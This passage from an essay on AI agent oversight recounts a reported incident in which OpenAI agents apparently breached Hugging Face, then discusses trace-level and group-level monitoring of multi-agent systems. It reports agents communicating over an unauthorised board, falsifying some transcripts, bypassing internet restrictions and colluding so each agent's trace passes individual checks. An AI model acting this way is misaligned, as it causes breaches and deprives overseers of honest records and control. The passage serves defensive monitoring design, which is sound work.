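Hugging Face therefore announced the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI made the connection. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that it had already done so. As with the school buses in Austin, an outsider had evidence of the breach and the company had the records that could explain it.

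OpenAI could have acted earlier on the agent behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

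OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents were working under reduced safeguards. The company claims in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident, which is plausible but is OpenAI's own judgment, made afterwards. A monitor also needs records that the agents cannot alter. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified.

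The correction extended well beyond the agents involved, to OpenAI's model training. In August the company announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A separate incident on 20 September led to a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

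### What rules on single actions miss

Even one agent can cause harm through a series of permitted actions. It might read a patient's file, which its job requires, and later send an email to an outside address, which is also allowed. The harm comes from doing both. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that most current safeguards, including AgentSpec, evaluate individual actions, and it proposes adding monitors that check the whole trace. With the "once" operator from the data-protection formulas, the missing rule could be:

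- □(send_outside → ¬◆read_private)

Checking this rule on each agent separately can miss a breach when two agents share the work. For example, one agent might read the file and post its contents on a board, and another might copy them into an email. The first never sends anything outside and the second never opens the file, so each agent's trace satisfies the formula, but their combined trace violates it. A monitor needs both agents' records in one place to detect the breach.

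A ban on all contact between agents would be simpler, because the first message would violate it. But a monitor can enforce the ban only on channels it covers, and in July the agents used a board that OpenAI had not authorised. Somebody therefore has to look for unexpected channels as well as forbidden messages.

Message limits for each agent would also have missed the scale of the exchange. Over the seven days that METR investigated, 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages, or about eight per agent per day. The average agent would have stayed under a limit of 50 a day, but the group was sending 10,000 messages a day when it should have sent none. A monitor that covered the board and counted messages across the whole group would have revealed this on the first day.

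The group's monitor should also be independent of the agents. Decentralised detection of emergence relies on agents to report what they observe, as the cars do in the simulated traffic jams, but agents cooperating to break a rule may not report one another.

The response also has to cover the whole group. Stopping one of 700 agents leaves the other 699 able to read everything it posted. It would be safer to close the channel and suspend every agent that used it until somebody has reviewed the messages. During a test, a false alarm does little more than waste time, so developers can set a low threshold for doing this. Agents that run a care home cannot all stop at once, because residents may need them, so their developers have to decide beforehand which tasks must continue and who will take them over.
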